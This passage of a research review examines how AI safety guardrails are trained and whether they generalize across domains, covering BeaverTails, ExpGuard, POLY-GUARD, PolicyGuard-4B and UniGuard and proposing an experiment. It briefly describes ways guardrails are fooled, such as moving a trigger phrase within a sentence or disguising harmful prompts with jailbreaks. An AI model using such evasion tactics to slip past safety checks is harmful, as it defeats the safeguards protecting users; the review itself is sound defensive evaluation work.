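Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent judgments produces a better reward model. Researchers could test this on factual questions, using pairs of answers in which they have verified which one is right, including some in which the wrong answer is more fluent. Three annotators would judge every pair and judge some again later. The researchers would train reward models on equally large sets of pairs chosen in three ways: at random, by unanimity, and by how consistently the annotators repeated their choices.

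The test set would have to include the pairs on which annotators disagreed. If the unanimous set produced the best model even on those pairs, losing hard cases would matter less than we would expect from the arithmetic. If that model did well on ordinary pairs but badly when the wrong answer was fluent, the annotators' agreement would reflect a shared mistake. And if selecting by consistency on repeated items did no better than selecting at random, there would be much less reason to pay for repeats.

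Questions about a community's views have no verified answer, so they need a different test. Researchers could ask two representative samples of 400 people the same question, and ask a third such sample a reworded version. If 60% of the first sample and 58% of the second found a lyric offensive, the split would be a stable fact about the community, even though its members disagree. But if only 45% of the third sample found it offensive, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, and the original 60% would partly reflect the question's wording.

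## Whether a guardrail trained on some domains works in others

A guardrail learns what to block from labeled examples, but developers may run it on requests that are very different from those examples. A hospital might install one trained mostly on insults, threats and requests for weapons. Whether it would catch a dangerous question about a drug depends on how well that training generalizes to medical requests.

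### How developers make the training data

Developers start with a safety policy listing the kinds of harm they want to block. They collect or generate examples, have people or language models label each one, and train a model to predict the labels. Some skip the labeling step by telling a language model to write text that breaks a particular rule and recording it as unsafe. Some also collect judgments about which response is safer.

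An early dataset with both labels and comparisons came from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*. They took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, answer them. More than 70 college-educated crowdworkers then followed a guideline with two stages:

1. Check the question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. Label the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any of them.
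2. Rank several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A safe answer always ranks above an unsafe one for harmlessness.

Under this guideline, a question-answer pair can count as safe even if the question is harmful. For example, the pair is safe if someone asks how to steal from a grocery store and the answer is that theft is illegal and has serious consequences. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

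Crowdworkers agreed on 81.7% of the safe-or-unsafe labels but only 60.9% of the harmlessness comparisons. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) is about 0.63 for the labels, 55% of which were "unsafe", and about 0.22 for the comparisons, assuming workers chose each answer equally often. The low agreement on comparisons is surprising because the guideline already determines the choice when one answer is safe and the other is unsafe. Agreement was presumably even lower on the remaining pairs, where workers had to decide which of two harmful answers was worse or which of two harmless ones was better.

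Ji and colleagues combined the two kinds of judgment in a "cost model", which gives more harmful answers higher scores. They added a term to the usual Bradley-Terry penalty:

extra penalty = −log sigmoid(s × cost), where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one

An answer with a cost of 2 adds a penalty of 0.13 if its label is "unsafe" and 2.13 if its label is "safe". Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This gives the scores a fixed zero point, which can't be set from comparisons alone. On test data, the cost model put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero and ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly.

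### How narrow coverage can mislead a guardrail

Training penalizes a guardrail for wrong labels, regardless of how it reached them. Suppose 100 training examples contain the phrase "credit card details" and 95 of them are unsafe. A model that always flags the phrase is right on 95 of these examples, so training does little to make it use the rest of the sentence. If a bank then uses the guardrail on its help desk, where nearly everyone who mentions card details wants to update their own, the guardrail will wrongly flag nearly every message that contains the phrase.

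Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, show something similar in existing guardrails. They revealed a request for credit card details a few words at a time and tracked each guardrail's estimate of how likely it was to be unsafe. The credit card phrase largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the decision. They also tried a version in which the card belonged to a fictional character, to test whether the guardrails took context into account.

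The same word can also be harmless in one domain and part of something harmful in another. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, give the example of "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Asking how to hide a bad haircut before a wedding is harmless, but someone who asks for "methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations" may want to make risky assets look safer than they are. A guardrail whose training data contain only the everyday meaning will probably let both requests through, because neither mentions anything that usually signals harm.

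Adding finance examples could create the opposite error. If every new example with the word "haircut" is about fraud, the guardrail may start to flag the wedding guest. Developers need both harmless and harmful finance examples, along with everyday ones, so that the word alone doesn't predict the label. Choi and colleagues included harmless prompts about sensitive technical subjects for this reason.

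ExpGuard is a guardrail for finance, medicine and law, built from a list of 2,646 technical terms. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts about each term, and three other language models sorted the examples into categories of harm. The researchers kept an example only if at least two of the three models chose the same category. To see what each part of the training data contributed, they removed one part at a time.

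The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guardrail with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%.

| Training data | Specialized prompts | Specialized responses | Public prompt tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 |
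| Without finance, medicine and law | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| Without real users' conversations | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.1 |
| Without human-written examples | 93.4 | 92.3 | 81.3 |

Removing the specialized data lowered performance on specialized prompts by eight points. Removing the human-written examples, which made up more of the training set, didn't lower performance on those prompts, so the drop doesn't come simply from having less data. This is direct evidence that narrow coverage limits a guardrail.

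The effect on responses was less than one point, smaller than the effect on prompts. Many of the safe responses were probably refusals, which look much the same in law as in medicine. A response that complies may also be more explicit about the harm than the prompt. Domain coverage seems to matter most when recognizing the harm takes specialized knowledge.

Even the eight points may partly reflect style, because the same process generated the training and test prompts. The labels are also less certain than the scores suggest. The researchers who had worked in banking checked the finance test labels and largely agreed with them (kappa 0.89 for prompts), but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest. Some labels are open to dispute, such as the "harmful" label on a prompt that asks how to make a risk-free profit from different bookmakers' odds, which the researchers themselves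 say isn't always illegal.

Choi and colleagues also disguised harmful prompts with jailbreaks, techniques for getting past safety systems. Some existing guardrails caught more of the disguised prompts than the originals. The researchers suspect that these guardrails had missed the harm in the technical language but recognized the form of the jailbreak.

### Nineteen guardrails in eight domains

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested existing guardrails on a much wider range of material. They gathered more than 150 policy documents, including company conduct rules, guidance from bar associations and European data protection law (GDPR), and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 safety rules. They then told language models with few safety restrictions to write texts that broke each rule, along with safe texts on the same topics. The labels came from these instructions, so a text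 labelled "safe" is one that a model was told to make safe, whether or not it succeeded.

The table shows F1 scores for six of the 19 guardrails in some of the domains.

| Guardrail | Messaging | GDPR | Finance | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46.7 | 50.9 | 46.9 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
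| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Most guardrails were strong in some domains and weak in others. WildGuard beat Granite Guardian on messaging by about five points but lost to it on education by more than ten. That reversal can't be explained by one domain being harder than the other. Kang and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian's developers concentrated on regulated business material, which would fit its high scores in finance and education.

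The small Llama Guard 3 has the most even scores across domains, but even scores don't show broad competence. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, labeling by coin flip would give an F1 of about 50 in every domain.

The comparison doesn't show that training coverage caused the gaps, because Kang and colleagues tested finished products without varying the training data. All six guardrails in the table did worse on code than on cybersecurity, perhaps because finding a flaw in a program is harder than recognizing a request for malware. Some low scores may also reflect a difference in policy. Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 3.4% on the GDPR texts, compared with 60.2% for Llama Guard 2. The newer model may have failed to recognize these violations, or its developers may not have intended it to enforce European privacy law.

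### Holding out one domain at a time

The most encouraging evidence comes from Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*. Their guardrail, PolicyGuard-4B, checks whether an AI agent that operates websites has broken a stated rule. They used five domains (Reddit, maps, the programming site GitLab, shopping, and shop administration), training the guardrail on four at a time and testing it on the fifth.

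The guardrail's accuracy averaged 93.3% on the four training domains and 90.8% on the fifth, which was left out of training. Accuracy on the left-out domains ranged from 90.2% for maps and Reddit to 91.7% for shopping. If the guardrail had mainly learned cues specific to each website, it should have done much worse on domains it wasn't trained on.

However, including the rule in every input made the task much easier, because the guardrail doesn't need to know a domain's standards. Wen and colleagues point out that buying alcohol may be fine on a shopping site but forbidden in a workplace purchasing system. A guardrail given the rule "do not buy alcohol" only has to check whether the agent bought any.

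All five domains also share one format. The same web agent produced the original records, and the researchers rewrote its actions as numbered steps with a fixed set of verbs, such as "click" and "submit". GPT-4o wrote the rules for every domain. Shopping and shop administration also overlap in subject, so a guardrail trained without the shopping data had still been trained on similar material.

The labels also came from one process. People labeled a sample to establish the guidelines, a language model, gpt-oss-120B, labeled the rest to match, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. When people independently relabeled 287 examples, they agreed with the existing labels 89.8% of the time. The guardrail matched the labels in an unfamiliar domain about as often. It may have learned some of the labeling model's tendencies as well as how to check rules in general, and those tendencies would carry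 over to a new domain within the same dataset.

### Benchmarks from other researchers

Other researchers' benchmarks remove much of this help. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested PolicyGuard-4B on two of them. DynaBench supplies a policy with each interaction, as PolicyGuard-4B's training data did. In ATBench, the guardrail must judge whether an agent behaved safely over a long series of actions, without being given a particular rule.

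| Test of PolicyGuard-4B | Same format as training | Same labeling process | Rule supplied | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out domain | yes | yes | yes | 90.9 |
| DynaBench | no | no | yes | 72.0 |
| ATBench | no | no | no | 7.1 |

PolicyGuard-4B's performance drops most when it has no rule to check, which suggests that it learned to apply rules more than to recognize harm. Three results can't establish this, since the benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty. But they show that a small loss on a held-out domain is a poor predictor of how a guardrail will do on a different kind of task.

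Pham and colleagues tried to solve the format problem. They took 1,000 examples from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation, as records of an agent using tools, and as records of several agents working together. They trained their guardrail, UniGuard, to classify all these versions and to represent versions of the same case similarly, so that its representation of a request to leak private data would be close to that of a tool call that leaked the data.

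UniGuard's F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4 on ATBench, from 4.3 to 64.8 on Wen and colleagues' benchmark, and from 56.7 to 74.9 on DynaBench. Its training examples came from the same public datasets that many guardrails use, so an unfamiliar format may explain part of what looks like poor transfer between domains. The rewriting also added some new content, though, because the agent records covered 14 kinds of failure, such as choosing an unsafe tool.

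The researchers then added training examples based on policies from Wen and colleagues' benchmark.

| Benchmark | UniGuard | With added policies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench (source of the policies) | 64.8 | 70.3 | 5.5 |
| DynaBench | 74.9 | 75.3 | 0.4 |
| ATBench | 66.4 | 66.5 | 0.1 |

About 42% of the examples in PolicyGuardBench are violations, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 59.5. The added policies therefore roughly doubled UniGuard's advantage over that crude strategy, but helped very little elsewhere.

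The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a domain from that of its dataset, because the new examples matched PolicyGuardBench in rules and style as well as subject. So it doesn't establish that training on a domain helps only in that domain, though the results look that way. Pham and colleagues also say they studied generalization across formats and make no claim about entirely new domains or policies.

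A guardrail may not perform well on an outside dataset even when the dataset covers the same subject and the same list of harms. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes CompanionGuard, a guardrail for conversations with AI companions. On an outside dataset with the same 13 categories of harm, its accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.1% for Llama Guard 3, a general guardrail. That is a difference of about six of the 1,391 conversations. A guardrail that labeled every conversation "safe" would have been right on 69.8%. On another companion dataset, where the task was to name the type of harm, CompanionGuard had a clearer advantage over a version of Llama Guard adapted to the same policy.

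### Differences in the meaning of "harmful"

Some apparent failures of transfer are disagreements about labels. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained safety classifiers on the public *WildGuard* dataset and tested them on three other datasets. The classifiers found most of the harmful texts but also flagged many that the new datasets counted as harmless. The paper attributes the extra flags mainly to different standards for what counts as harmful.

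Suppose a broad standard counts 200 of 1,000 messages as harmful and a narrow one counts only 100 of those 200. A guardrail that applies the broad standard perfectly would have 100% recall but only 50% precision on a test that uses the narrow one, for an F1 of 67. It would seem to have failed to transfer, even though it made no mistakes by the standard it was trained on. Rewriting the policy and relabeling the data might fix this, but collecting examples from more domains would not.

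How developers train the guardrail matters too. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, a guardrail that hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It picks the label that makes the text easier to reconstruct. Every word contributes to the score, so a single phrase should have less influence. Trained on 40,000 examples from two public datasets, LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 on seven separate benchmarks, although some competitors started from stronger language models. Developers may therefore be able to improve a guardrail's performance in other domains without collecting training data from more of them.

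### Whether annotator guidance limits coverage

The ExpGuard experiment supports the claim that the domains covered in training limit how well a guardrail works, at least for specialized prompts. The claim that poor guidance for annotators limits this coverage is still an inference, because none of the guardrail studies described here gave annotators different instructions and measured the effect on a guardrail in new domains.

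A guardrail trained on some domains may not work in others. Standards of quality differ by domain, people rate the harmfulness of equivalent requests inconsistently, and the crowdworkers for BeaverTails often disagreed about which answer was less harmful. Annotation guidelines can also restrict which domains are covered. NVIDIA, for example, instructed annotators to skip medical, legal and financial advice.

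But other causes may matter more. Ji and colleagues had few examples of child abuse and animal abuse, even though both were categories in their guideline, and better instructions could not have added more. Choi and colleagues say they didn't have the resources for experts to check the medical and legal labels.

Language models now also do much of the work annotators used to do. If they can label finance prompts nearly as well as people from banking, as the ExpGuard check suggests, guidance for human annotators may limit coverage less than it once did. Developers still have to write instructions for the models and need people to check the labels.

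### A direct test

To test the inference, researchers would need to vary domain coverage and guidance separately. They could build a narrow training set from everyday conversation and social media, and a wide one that also includes finance, medicine and law. Both sets should have the same number of examples, so that the wide set doesn't help just because it is larger.

Two randomly assigned groups of annotators would label the same texts. One group would get a brief definition of harm, and the other would also get a page of worked cases for each domain, such as the two meanings of "haircut". The researchers would then train four guardrails, one for each combination of coverage and guidance, and repeat the training several times to average out chance differences.

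They would test all four in domains missing from both training sets, such as hiring and education. People should write the test examples independently of the training data, and experts in each domain should agree on the labels. Otherwise a guardrail could do well by recognizing the style of its training examples, or do badly because the test defined harm differently than its training data did.

The accuracies below are made up to show what each outcome would mean.

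| Possible outcome | Narrow, brief guideline | Narrow, detailed guideline | Wide, brief guideline | Wide, detailed guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor guidance limits the benefit of coverage | 70% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Coverage helps regardless of guidance | 70% | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| Guidance helps regardless of coverage | 70% | 78% | 71% | 79% |

In the first outcome, extra domains add two points under the brief guideline and nine under the detailed one. The gain is seven points larger under the detailed guideline, as expected if the inference is right. With 2,000 test examples, the standard error of this difference would be about two points, so researchers could detect a seven-point difference but probably not one of two or three points.

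The experiment should include comparisons as well as labels, because Guo and colleagues stated the open problem about comparisons. Annotators could choose the less harmful of two responses, and the researchers could train cost models on those choices, as Ji and colleagues did. They could also give both guidelines to a language model and train guardrails on its labels. If the detailed guideline helped people but not the language model, developers who rely on model-made labels would do better to spend on new examples and expert checks.
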